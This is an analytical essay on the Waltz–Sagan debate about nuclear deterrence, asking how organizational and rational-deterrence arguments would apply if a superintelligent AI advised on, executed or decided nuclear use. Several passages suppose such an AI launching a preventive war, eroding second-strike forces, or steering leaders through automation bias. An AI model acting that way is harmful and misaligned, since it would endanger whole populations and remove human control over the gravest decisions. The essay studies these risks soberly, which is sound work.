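# Organizational failure versus rational deterrence: nuclear stability under superintelligent command

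## What nuclear deterrence requires, and what superintelligent command would mean

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Political scientists have argued for decades about how reliable it is. Kenneth Waltz held that nuclear weapons make war so costly that any state facing them becomes careful, whoever governs it. Scott Sagan replied that military organizations run the weapons, and that their biases, rigid routines and private interests can cause a deliberate or accidental war that serves no national interest. Both were writing about human beings, so their causal claims might apply only in part if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, ran a nuclear arsenal instead.

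Waltz (1924–2013), an American theorist of international politics, set out his side in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Its subtitle, "More May Be Better", referred to nuclear-armed states. Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy for the staff of the US Joint Chiefs in the mid-1980s, published his answer in the journal *International Security* in spring 1994. Waltz and Sagan then presented both cases in a book, also titled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists two later editions. The 2002 edition added India and Pakistan, terrorism and missile defense, and the 2012 edition added Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the proposal to abolish nuclear weapons.

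The book is about what happens when more states get nuclear weapons, but neither argument really depends on the state being new to them. Waltz thought we could know whether a state's leaders can be deterred without studying them. Sagan took his evidence first from the United States because its military is highly professional and under strong civilian control, and he reasoned that any failings found there would probably be worse elsewhere. Both men therefore made general claims about what governs the use of nuclear weapons, and we can ask whether those claims would still hold if a superintelligence were in command, though the answers are mostly inference.

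### Deterrence, second strikes and two kinds of first strike

Waltz defined deterrence as stopping someone from doing something by frightening him, and he distinguished it from defense. A state with strong fortifications dissuades an attacker because the attack would fail. This was the strategy behind the Maginot Line, France's chain of forts facing Germany. A state with a purely deterrent force cannot stop an attack, so it can only threaten to make the attacker lose more than he gains.

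Rational deterrence theory holds that states avoid attacking nuclear rivals because the damage retaliation could do outweighs any gain. Let G be the value of what an attacker hopes to win, C the damage retaliation would do, and p the probability of retaliation. A government that weighs these will not attack if p × C is greater than G. Because nuclear weapons make C enormous, even a small p can be enough to deter. If, for illustration, losing several cities is a thousand times as bad as winning a border province is good, then a one-in-a-thousand chance of retaliation cancels the gain.

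The value of p depends on what the victim still has after the attack. Deterrence therefore depends much more on a second-strike force, meaning a nuclear force that could survive an attack and retaliate, than on the size of the peacetime arsenal. Waltz accepted that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy much of the American land-based missile force by the mid-1980s. He thought this changed little, since thousands of warheads at sea and thousands of bombs in the air would remain.

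A state might strike first for two reasons. It might start a preventive war while it is stronger, to avoid fighting a stronger rival later, or it might launch a pre-emptive strike because it believes an attack is imminent. Waltz argued that if each of two states could wreck the other's forces in one surprise attack, each has a reason to go first, if only for fear that the other will. Secure second-strike forces largely remove that reason, because going first no longer disarms the other side. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls the result strategic stability, meaning that two sides that both wish to avoid war feel no pressure to shoot first even in a crisis.

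Preventive war is harder to remove in this way because it is motivated by a forecast. A government may be confident that its rival plans no attack this year and still prefer to fight before the rival grows stronger. Israel acted on such a forecast when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981.

### The three requirements

Sagan's chapter "More Will Be Worse" in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a revision of his 1994 article, contains a list of what stable deterrence needs in practice:

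1. **No preventive war.** A state that already has nuclear weapons must not attack a rival that is still building them.
2. **Survivable forces.** Both sides must be able to do unacceptable damage, and enough of each side's force must be able to survive a first strike and retaliate.
3. **No accidental or unauthorized use.** Neither arsenal may be prone to going off by mistake or at the hands of someone without authority.

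Waltz had drawn up his own list in 1981. Like Sagan, he required that some part of the force appear able to survive and that the weapons be safe from accident and unauthorized use. Instead of a ban on preventive war, he required that the force's survival not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. The lists differ because Waltz was describing the physical properties of a deterrent force, while Sagan was describing what organizations have to do, or refrain from doing, throughout a nuclear rivalry. Waltz dealt with preventive war separately, as something states would have little reason to attempt.

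Sagan's list is better for testing a commander, human or otherwise, though false alarms don't fit neatly under any one of his requirements. They bear on both survivability and accident prevention. A force that can survive only by launching on warning is not survivable in any useful sense, and a launch on a false warning is a kind of accident even when every officer involved has followed orders.

Waltz and Sagan agreed that states have an interest in meeting these requirements, but disagreed about whether that interest is enough. Waltz and other optimists expected states to meet them because the benefit is so obvious. Sagan thought it was a mistake to infer that states will do what benefits them, because what a state does is often the output of organizations whose rationality is limited and whose parts have different goals. He distinguished this from the more familiar criticism that some leaders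 lack the intelligence or emotional stability to make deterrence work.

Sagan had no occasion to apply this distinction to a superintelligent commander. Such a commander would directly address the worry about stupid or unstable leaders. It would not address the worry about organizations, or at least not yet, because Sagan's argument never depended on anyone being unintelligent.

### Always and never

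Making nuclear forces more likely to survive an attack can also make accidents more likely, and some safeguards against accidents can make the forces easier to disable. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who wrote *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992), calls this the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise.

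The dilemma arises in nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, procedures, sensors and communications that decide on, authorize and carry out nuclear use, or prevent it. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017), testimony to a US Senate committee, gives examples of what each half requires. For "always", the United States pays for communications that should survive a devastating attack and trains every level of command to offer the president a usable option. A rival that believed a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable would have a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. For "never", sensors inside a warhead block detonation unless the weapon has undergone the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude changes expected in its intended use. Launch crews authenticate their orders, and coded locks called permissive action links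 disable a weapon in the hands of a thief or a rogue officer.

The conflict is clearest in pre-delegation, the practice of giving lower commanders the authority and ability to fire, before a war begins. Pre-delegation thwarts an enemy who hopes to win by killing the leadership, but it also increases the number of people who could fire without permission or in confusion. A coded lock guards against unauthorized firing by an officer in the field, but it also blocks an authorized launch if the code never arrives.

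Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), adds that states move along this scale as a conflict develops. Some arsenals fail safe, so nothing is launched without an order from the center, while others fail deadly, so the people holding the weapons can still use them if they lose contact with the center. Narang judges from the open evidence that Pakistan keeps tight central control in peacetime but would probably hand usable weapons to field units early in a war with India, for fear of losing contact with them. China seems willing to wait until it has absorbed a nuclear strike before doing the same. British submarine crews always carry everything they need for a launch. Narang argues that every nuclear state gives up physical control at some point, but that the timing differs between states.

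One of Sagan's three requirements, the ban on preventive war, has no counterpart in Feaver's dilemma. An arsenal that always obeyed and never fired without orders would resolve the dilemma, but someone could still order its use in a preventive war. Reliable control of the weapons doesn't prevent a bad decision to use them, so it matters a great deal which part of the work a machine takes over.

### Superintelligence in the chain of command

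Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Because this definition concerns only ability, a system could satisfy it and still pursue a goal that its builders never intended, or depend on a sensor that fails. A state might also own a superintelligence and give it no authority over its missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that advanced AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, which would threaten the survivable forces that deterrence requires, even if no AI were in the chain of command. They also expect some leaders to apply preventive logic to AI itself and consider sabotaging a rival's project before it succeeds.

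Superintelligent command is an arrangement in which a superintelligence makes, or in practice determines, decisions about nuclear forces. It could do so as an adviser, as an executor of human orders, or as the decider.

**Adviser.** The system interprets warnings, estimates what the enemy intends and proposes options, and a human chooses. AI is now moving into a modest version of this role. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command and control to process more information faster. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes one American project, software from the defense contractor Northrop Grumman that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Human operators still interpret the data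 from early-warning systems.

An AI adviser can do harm even without any authority to act. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify the blind spots in human judgment, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Agahi objects that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell a real threat from a launch that poses none. A superintelligence would presumably have that context, so her objection weakens as the adviser improves. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own, seems to become a greater concern. A president who has only a few minutes to decide, and whose adviser has always been right before, has good reason to defer. The adviser may then effectively determine the outcome, even though the president formally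 makes the decision.

**Executor.** People decide, and the machine carries out the decision. It authenticates the order, keeps the links open, prepares the weapons and launches them. This role bears most directly on the always/never dilemma. States delegate because they fear losing the connection between leader and launcher. A reliable agent at the launcher, one that could neither panic nor be bribed, might make it more certain that a valid order is carried out, with less added risk of accidental or unauthorized use. An unreliable agent, however, would already be past the locks that are supposed to stop it. In either case, human beings would still decide whether to begin a preventive war.

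The Soviet Perimeter system is a crude Cold War precedent, though it used no AI in the modern sense. Accounts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz reports that most suggest it would notify the General Staff on detecting a nuclear attack and, if no reply came, transfer launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to broadcast the order.

**Decider.** The system itself chooses whether to use nuclear weapons, when, and against what. All three of Sagan's requirements then depend on what the system is trying to achieve, including the ban on preventive war, which an executor could not break on its own without disobeying. Feaver told the Senate that engineers had been able for decades to remove people entirely from the launch sequence, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought this "foolhardy in the extreme". His reason was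 that people introduce risks but can also notice that something is wrong and stop it. This is clearly a strong argument against using a machine that follows fixed rules, but it is much less clear whether it is as strong against one with better judgment than the president, a case Feaver was not addressing.

The commander's structure matters as well as its role. A state might rely on one system or on many agents, some of them perhaps copies of the same model, that divide the work of warning, planning, communication and launch. A single system would have no rival departments and so might avoid the internal conflict Sagan describes, but a flaw in it would affect every decision. Many agents could check one another if they did not all share the same flaw, but they might also bring back the conflicts of an ordinary bureaucracy. Sagan quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who attributed conflict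 in organizations to their structure rather than to the kind of people in them. If Perrow was right, more intelligent members alone would not end such conflict.

No superintelligence is publicly known to hold any of these roles, and several nuclear-armed states have said they will keep such decisions in human hands. The question is therefore what would happen if a state did hand those decisions to a superintelligence. Direct evidence is scarce even for much weaker systems. Horowitz, who considers only algorithms built for particular tasks, judges that it is still too early to assess empirically how the use of AI in the nuclear domain affects stability.

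## Waltz's case that nuclear weapons make states careful

Waltz began with the situation states are in before turning to their weapons. No authority stands above states to protect them, a condition theorists of international politics call anarchy, so each state has to look after its own security. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he inferred that the chances of peace depend on how much states can secure without fighting and how much they would lose by fighting. If the losses from war rise relative to the possible gains, war becomes less likely, even between states that hate each other.

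Waltz illustrated this with two crises. In 1853 and 1854 Britain and France expected to beat Russia easily. They blundered into the Crimean War with little information and vague plans, pandered to their own people's war fever, and gave more attention to an ally's whim than to Russia's situation. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev faced a possible nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and both became extremely cautious. Waltz attributed the difference to how severe the consequences of a mistake would have been.

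Nuclear weapons also make the damage from a war easy to foresee. The course of a conventional war is hard to predict, so leaders can talk themselves into one. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though it could hope to win only if several unlikely things went its way. States could take such gambles because even the loser would suffer only limited damage. In a nuclear war, a country might lose at least as many cities as its enemy can deliver warheads, and leaders can understand that without carefully estimating the balance of forces. Waltz thought that a government asking "Do we expect to lose one city or two, two cities or ten?" would stop weighing risks and look for ways to avoid them.

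### How small a chance of retaliation is enough

Comparing p × C with the gain G, as above, treats the attacker as keeping the prize even if the victim retaliates. It is more realistic to suppose that retaliation costs him the prize too. With L for his loss in that case, and p still the probability of retaliation, the attack pays only if

(1 − p)G > pL,

which is the same as saying that p must be less than G/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, so a chance of retaliation above about 0.1% still deters. Waltz wrote no such formula and would probably have distrusted the precision, but it captures his claim that a slight risk of great damage is enough.

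The threshold is much higher in a conventional war. If failure would be only twice as bad as success would be good, then L = 2 and the threshold is one in three. A government that puts its chance of failure at 25% will attack and one that puts it at 40% will not, so peace may depend on how accurate its intelligence is. With L = 1,000, a government facing a true 10% chance of nuclear retaliation could underestimate it fiftyfold and still decide, correctly, not to attack.

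The probability p is the chance that two conditions, which Waltz discussed separately, both hold: some of the victim's weapons survive and reach their targets, and the victim chooses to use them. The second condition has long been a problem for deterrence theory. Once deterrence has failed, the victim gains nothing by destroying the enemy's cities and may bring more warheads down on its own, so carrying out the threat may be irrational. Waltz admitted this but thought it the wrong thing to worry about, because no attacker could count on the victim's restraint. If we give each condition only a 10% chance, p is still 1%, ten times the threshold.

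The value of p also varies. Waltz argued that the higher the stakes and the closer an attacker comes to winning, the more surely he invites retaliation. A state therefore can't make aggression worthwhile by seeking a larger gain, and it can safely fight only for minor ones. He also expected defenders to care more about keeping their territory than attackers care about taking it, which makes a threat to retaliate for an invasion of the homeland easier to believe. He thought the threat lost its credibility where ownership was disputed. This fits the 1973 war, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on occupied land even though Israel was already widely believed to have the bomb. But the qualification also makes the theory harder to refute, since one can always decide after an attack that the interest at stake was not vital.

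Because the margin is wide, Waltz's argument does not require leaders to be rational in any demanding sense. He borrowed the phrase "sensitive to costs" from the Israeli strategist Shai Feldman, who had argued that this sensitivity led Arab rulers to avoid excessive risks without intricate calculation. Waltz wrote that nuclear peace depends on rulers' "aversion to running catastrophic risks".

On Waltz's account, more intelligence adds little to deterrence. If the risk is a hundred times the threshold for deterrence, a dull leader and a brilliant one will both be deterred. A superintelligent commander would estimate the odds far better than any general staff, but the extra accuracy would hardly matter. Intelligence doesn't settle whether the commander would mind losing cities as a human ruler does.

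The margin is wide, however, partly because the attacker doesn't know where all the warheads are or how the victim will respond. A superintelligence that could find every launcher might push p below the threshold and know it had done so, in which case its greater intelligence would remove a reason for caution.

### Unstable governments, reckless leaders and small arsenals

Waltz was writing for readers who mostly accepted that deterrence worked between Washington and Moscow but doubted that it would work elsewhere, partly because some governments were unstable. He replied that a nuclear program needs years of steady administration, which governments struggling to survive from month to month can't supply, and that officers with political ambitions would rather command troops. A state might build its weapons in calm times and fall apart later, but he could not see what use they would be in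 a struggle for power, since the contenders would have nothing sensible to aim at. If one side in a civil war did fire a warhead at the other's stronghold, he thought the result would be a national tragedy and not an international one. This argument covers deliberate use but barely addresses who guards the weapons while the government is collapsing.

Waltz replied that reckless leaders are usually reckless only when they risk little. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, yet he quickly stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. Muammar Qaddafi's Libya and Egypt exchanged air raids in July 1977, but both kept the fighting limited. "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule", Waltz wrote, and he thought this held for cruel and erratic rulers too.

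Hitler is the hard case for Waltz's argument. Waltz held that Hitler's calculations between 1936 and 1939 were realistic, and that a threat of immediate mass death in Germany would almost surely have deterred him. He conceded that the Hitler of 1945 might have fired nuclear weapons at everyone as the Allied armies closed in. But he argued that no country would press a nuclear state to the point of decisive defeat, and that a ruler facing certain defeat may find that nobody obeys him. Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945, and no one responded. This second safeguard depends on subordinates who can refuse orders. If a superintelligence both made the decision and carried it out, there might be no one to refuse.

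Waltz argued that small nuclear arsenals do not invite a first strike, as many people thought, because the weapons are small, light and easy to hide. He said a poor state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals suspect it had more. To destroy them all, an attacker would have to know how many warheads there were and where each one was, and know that none would move or be fired before his own weapons arrived. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying all of them.

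The inequality shows how much certainty a disarming strike requires. Suppose the victim has ten warheads, each survives independently of the others, and any survivor will hit a city. If the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each warhead, at least one survives about 65% of the time. To reduce that risk to below 0.1%, the attacker's chance of failing to destroy any given warhead has to be under about 1 in 10,000.

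The same reasoning led Waltz to think that the weak could deter the strong. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as losing a fifth to a fourth of its population and at least half of its industry. Waltz called such requirements absurdly high. In 1979 China had perhaps 160 missiles at most, of doubtful accuracy, and 80 obsolete bombers. One analyst believed that the Soviet Union had located nearly all of this force. Waltz replied that "nearly all" was not good enough, because no political aim was worth losing several Soviet cities and possibly Moscow.

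Waltz said much less about the organizations that would hide, guard and fire these weapons. He thought that soldiers might well be more cautious than civilians, and that every nuclear state had strong reasons to keep its weapons safe from accident. Sagan disputed both points.

### An objection about who starts wars

The inequality describes an attacker who calculates and a defender who waits. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of the revised Waltz–Sagan book in The National Interest, objects that many wars don't begin this way. In 1939, neither Britain nor Germany wanted to fight the other, but each refused to give way over Poland and hoped the other would. If both sides had nuclear weapons, each government would fear escalation, but it would also know that its opponent did too, and could try to exploit the opponent's fear. If both believed Waltz, each would expect the other to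 back down, and a confrontation could become very dangerous.

The Cuban crisis, one of Waltz's own examples, gives this objection some support. The reviewer notes that American leaders accepted a showdown knowing it could lead to general war, and that without a settlement they would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October, when they believed some of the missiles there would be operational. It is hard to believe they put the risk of nuclear retaliation below one in a thousand. Waltz could answer that backing down also had disadvantages, which the simple inequality leaves out, and that both sides did eventually pull back. But including those disadvantages raises the threshold and narrows the margin that made intelligence unimportant.

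The reviewer also disputes the claim that acquiring the bomb makes a state cautious. Soviet foreign policy hardened after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and the winter of 1950–51 was among the darkest periods of the Cold War.

### Statistical tests

Political scientists have tried to test Waltz's claim with data beyond a few famous crises. They usually take every pair of states in every year, record whether the two fought a war or had a lesser military dispute, and compare pairs in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. He also found that nuclear weapons allowed more risk-taking in low-intensity disputes, a pattern known as the stability–instability paradox. Rivals who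 are confident that neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight on a smaller scale.

The result on war did not hold up well. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing*, reported that a computational error in the 2009 analysis had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reran the test with methods they considered more appropriate and found no significant difference in war or low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state did not have more war but did have more low-level conflict, apparently because states expand their interests after getting the bomb.

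Data sets of this kind are too small to support a figure like 2.7 million. Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* (2021) counts 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1954 and 2010, for a total of 1,115 pair-years. By a standard rule of thumb, a record of no wars in n independent trials is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to 3/n. So even if none of these pairs had ever fought, the rate could be as high as one war in about 370 pair-years, or roughly one every eight years with all 44 pairs in existence. The same scarcity of data limits what we can conclude from Bell and Miller, whose finding of no significant difference does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect.

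With so few cases, a single war matters a great deal. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith note that the fighting passed 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for a war, although the theorist Robert Powell uses it as an example of low-level conflict. If Kargil counts as a war, it is a counterexample to the strongest version of Waltz's claim, but he did allow for limited clashes over disputed land.

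The comparison group is a problem too. On the conflict index that Bailo and Goldsmith use, pairs of nuclear states average 0.25, pairs with one nuclear state 0.04, and pairs with none 0.01. Most of the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about, so these averages hardly show that nuclear weapons cause conflict. Rauchhaus gave each such pair the same weight as India and Pakistan. Bell and Miller controlled for earlier conflict but still included the irrelevant pairs.

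Bailo and Goldsmith instead used synthetic control. They used a weighted mix of other pairs of countries to estimate how much a pair of rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons. They had enough data for India–Pakistan, China–India and North Korea–United States, and only one of the three showed the rise in conventional conflict that the paradox predicts.

Other tests suggest a more modest effect than the one Waltz claimed. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in turning to violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Kyungwon Suh reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023). He found no robust evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive, but nuclear-armed states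 were less often targets of military disputes. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh 2022) suggests that a nuclear threat is more believable when a state is defending its own territory than when it is seizing someone else's, which is close to Waltz's reasoning.

Some of the rivalry may have moved into indirect conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of such conflict to the data and found that two nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. I expect this would not have troubled Waltz, but it means that states can be cautious about direct war and still do a good deal of fighting.

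### Peace among the great powers since 1945

Waltz relied heavily on the fact that the great powers had fought no general war since 1945. Only twenty-one years had separated the two world wars, and by 1980 the peace had lasted thirty-five. He credited it to both nuclear weapons and bipolarity, which arrived at almost the same time. He thought bipolarity, the division of power between two dominant states, made threats clearer and miscalculation rarer. We can't determine from the Cold War record how much each of the two contributed. The peace has lasted about as long again since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which suggests that bipolarity was not essential.

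The peace has other possible explanations. Leaders who had lived through the Second World War may have dreaded a third even without atomic bombs, and both superpowers came out of the war with much they wanted to keep. The length of the peace also depends on which conflicts we count. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea until 1953, and Soviet and Chinese forces clashed on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons.

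South Asia offers a partial comparison of how states behave before and after acquiring nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists Kargil and then militarized crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and credits deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war. Park (2026), however, argues in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* that the conflicts of 2025 show a lowered threshold for conventional war among states that have nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed backers. The two views are compatible, since violence may have become easier to start while still stopping well short of nuclear use.

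The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war between them. If the chance of one had been 10% a year, they would have had about 3 chances in 10,000 of getting this far, so we can fairly reject the idea that nuclear rivals are that careless. At 1% a year, they would have had a 46% chance, and at 0.01%, over 99%. The record is therefore poor evidence for distinguishing a risk of 1% a year from one a hundred times lower. Waltz's claim in the revised book that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero" requires the lower risk.

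## Sagan's case that military organizations undermine deterrence

Waltz reasoned that the danger a state faces will make its government careful. But a government that wants survivable weapons and no needless wars has to rely on its military for both, and Sagan argued in *More Will Be Worse* that professional militaries, left to themselves, will often provide neither. He drew on organization theory, which studies how routines, limited attention and internal conflict shape what large organizations do.

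Earlier critics of Waltz had mostly described dangers in particular regions. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, explains that they needed a theory of their own because no two nuclear states have fought a full-scale war, so pessimists can't point to the disaster they fear. They have to argue that the good outcomes so far were partly luck, and a general account of how organizations behave gives them grounds for that claim.

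### Bounded rationality and internal politics

People in an organization may intend to act rationally and still fall short, because they have limited information, time and capacity to calculate. Organization theorists call this bounded rationality. Nobody can work out from scratch each day what thousands of people should do, so organizations rely on standard procedures. Their members look for information where training and past experience have taught them to look. They often satisfice, taking the first acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. They are also prone to goal displacement, a drift from the organization's real purpose to some narrow measure of it. An air force that exists to deter attack might come to judge itself by how many bombers it owns.

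The other part of Sagan's theory is political. Units within an organization have their own interests, such as budget or autonomy, which may conflict with the needs of the whole. Weapon crews want different things from their commanders, and a single service wants different things from the joint staff. A service can rationally pursue its own size and independence and leave the country with the wrong forces. Better information might correct a biased search, but it would do little about a conflict of interest, since the people involved may already understand the situation.

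Neither strand requires a foolish or unstable leader, and Waltz's argument does not require a brilliant one. In *Reckless States and Realism*, the international relations theorist John Mearsheimer notes that scholars often take Waltz to assume rational states, although Waltz repeatedly said that his general theory rejects this assumption. Waltz thought that making foreign policy was too complicated for anyone to expect fine calculation from political leaders.

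Waltz and Sagan therefore disagreed less about how rational people are than about whose fears matter. Waltz was thinking of a ruler who might lose his country. Sagan pointed out that a deterrent depends largely on people who worry day to day about other losses, such as a smaller budget or an embarrassing hearing in Congress.

### Why officers favor preventive war

In the book he wrote with Sagan, Waltz divided a rival's nuclear program into two stages. Before the rival has a bomb, an attacker doesn't have to fear nuclear retaliation, but the rival can rebuild, so the attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy the country. Waltz called either course "forbiddingly difficult". Once the rival has even a rudimentary nuclear force, the attacker risks severe punishment and has no rational incentive to strike. Waltz also believed that soldiers are no more likely than civilians to recommend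 force in a crisis.

Sagan allowed that this might be true of military interventions in general. When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers all recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea. But Sagan gave five reasons why officers should look more favorably than civilians on preventive war in particular:

1. **Selection and training.** People who choose a military career, and whom that career then shapes, tend to regard war as inevitable in the long run and to put less hope in diplomacy. If war is coming anyway, it's better to fight while ahead.
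2. **A narrow idea of victory.** Officers learn to define victory as the defeat of enemy forces, which leaves out the diplomatic, moral and domestic costs of starting a war.
3. **A taste for the offensive.** An attacker can follow his own plans under conditions he controls, and a decisive blow may reduce casualties and avoid a stalemate.
4. **Incremental planning.** Military planners concentrate on the immediate war and neglect the problem of managing the world after it.
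5. **Division of labor.** Managing the postwar world is the politicians' job, and officers, like most members of large organizations, attend to their own.

These biases all affect a comparison between war now and war later. If, for example, war now would do a country 10 units of harm and war later would do it 40, fighting now looks better to anyone who puts the chance of a later war above one in four. An officer who thinks war is inevitable will put the chance far above that. If he also leaves out the burden of governing a conquered country, he will put the harm from war now below 10.

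Several of these biases come from the officer's assignment, so greater intelligence would not remove them. A superintelligent commander ordered only to defeat the enemy, and not responsible for the aftermath, might well judge a preventive war as those officers did. This is an inference from Sagan's argument, which was about human staffs.

Much in the American record supports Sagan. In September 1945, a secret report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, called for readiness to act abroad before an enemy could strike first. In September 1950, Truman fired Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, for advocating preventive nuclear war to the press. Other generals, including Curtis LeMay, privately expressed sympathy for the idea, and official Air Force manuals continued to support it.

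Preventive war was again considered at the highest levels of government under Eisenhower. Project Control, a 1953–54 Air War College study, proposed taking control of Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow accepted an ultimatum. The ultimatum would have required Moscow to withdraw its troops from Eastern Europe, end its alliance with China and dissolve the Cominform, the body through which it coordinated foreign communist parties. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was briefed on the study in July 1954 and responded enthusiastically. State Department officials complained that it was "simply another version of preventive war".

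General Nathan Twining of the Air Force had made the most extreme case in an August 1953 memorandum. He warned that the Soviet Union would eventually be able to destroy the United States. If America had not reached its objectives by other means before then, he wrote, it had to be ready for decisions that might involve general war, or it would be leaving its survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". Radford gave the National Security Council calmer advice in November 1954. He acknowledged that official policy prohibited preventive war, but predicted a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States only reacted to communist moves. He said the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had a large supply of atomic weapons.

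Truman appears to have rejected preventive war quickly, mostly on moral and domestic political grounds. NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, argued that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. It added that many Americans and the allies in Western Europe would find the attack repugnant. Eisenhower had no moral objection, but he doubted that war was inevitable, because America had a deterrent and he hoped the Soviet system would eventually fall from within. He also couldn't see what a victory would be good for. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers to imagine the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, starving and without a government. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he said.

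Neither president attacked, as Waltz expected. His theory attributes such restraint to fear that a few Soviet bombs might reach American cities, but Sagan does not report that fear among either man's reasons. The closest reason he reports is Eisenhower's trust in the American deterrent, which made a later war seem less likely and so weakened the case for an early one.

Eisenhower is an awkward case for Sagan too. He had spent most of his adult life in the army, so if selection and training were enough to make preventive war attractive, he should have favored it. But as president he would have had to deal with the aftermath himself, which is why his refusal fits Sagan's point about the division of labor much better than his point about military careers. Some civilians did favor preventive war during Truman's presidency, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John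 von Neumann, so exceptional intelligence evidently did not stop people from supporting it.

Sagan found a similar split between officers and civilians in later cases. In the early 1960s, the Joint Chiefs thought a conventional strike on China's nuclear sites was feasible and recommended also considering a nuclear one. Senior State Department officials, however, expected a nuclear China to stay weak and cautious. In 1969, the Soviet military prepared for a possible strike on China by practicing bombing runs on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but the Politburo did not approve the strike.

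The civilians in these cases were less firmly opposed to attacking than Truman had been. Officials under Kennedy and Johnson approached Moscow hoping it would join or at least tolerate an attack on China. They held back partly because Moscow refused and might have retaliated. The Politburo held back at least partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert. In both cases another nuclear power helped prevent the attack, which is closer to Waltz's view.

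### Why militaries neglect survivable forces

Waltz thought survivable forces, Sagan's second requirement, easy to achieve. Sagan again gave five reasons for doubting that a military would build them unprompted.

Sagan gives several reasons why military organizations may fail to build nuclear forces that can survive an attack. Money spent on a concrete shelter can't buy another bomber, so a service that wants a bigger budget may end up with more weapons that are no harder to destroy. Protecting a force often requires new missions and new units, which existing units resist out of tradition. Officers who plan to fire first, or to launch on warning, see little need for weapons that can survive an attack. Military routines are slow to change, and an enemy can learn to recognize them. Finally, organizations learn mainly from failure, so they may not discover a nuclear force's weaknesses until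 somebody attacks it.

In the mid-1950s, the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers, planned to send them to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union in a crisis. The plan followed habits from the Second World War, when no enemy could strike the bases of American long-range bombers. By the 1950s, a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed many of the aircraft on the ground. Air Force regulations made this worse by requiring the command to crowd each base's facilities together to save on pipelines, utilities and roads. This is a clear case of goal displacement, because the rule put peacetime savings ahead of protecting the bombers in war.

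Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, pointed out the danger. Officers at the command resisted because they feared that outsiders would interfere more widely in their operations and that the study would embarrass the Air Force before Congress. The analysts eventually went around them and briefed senior Air Force leaders. The command then changed its plans so that the bombers would stay at American bases and refuel in flight.

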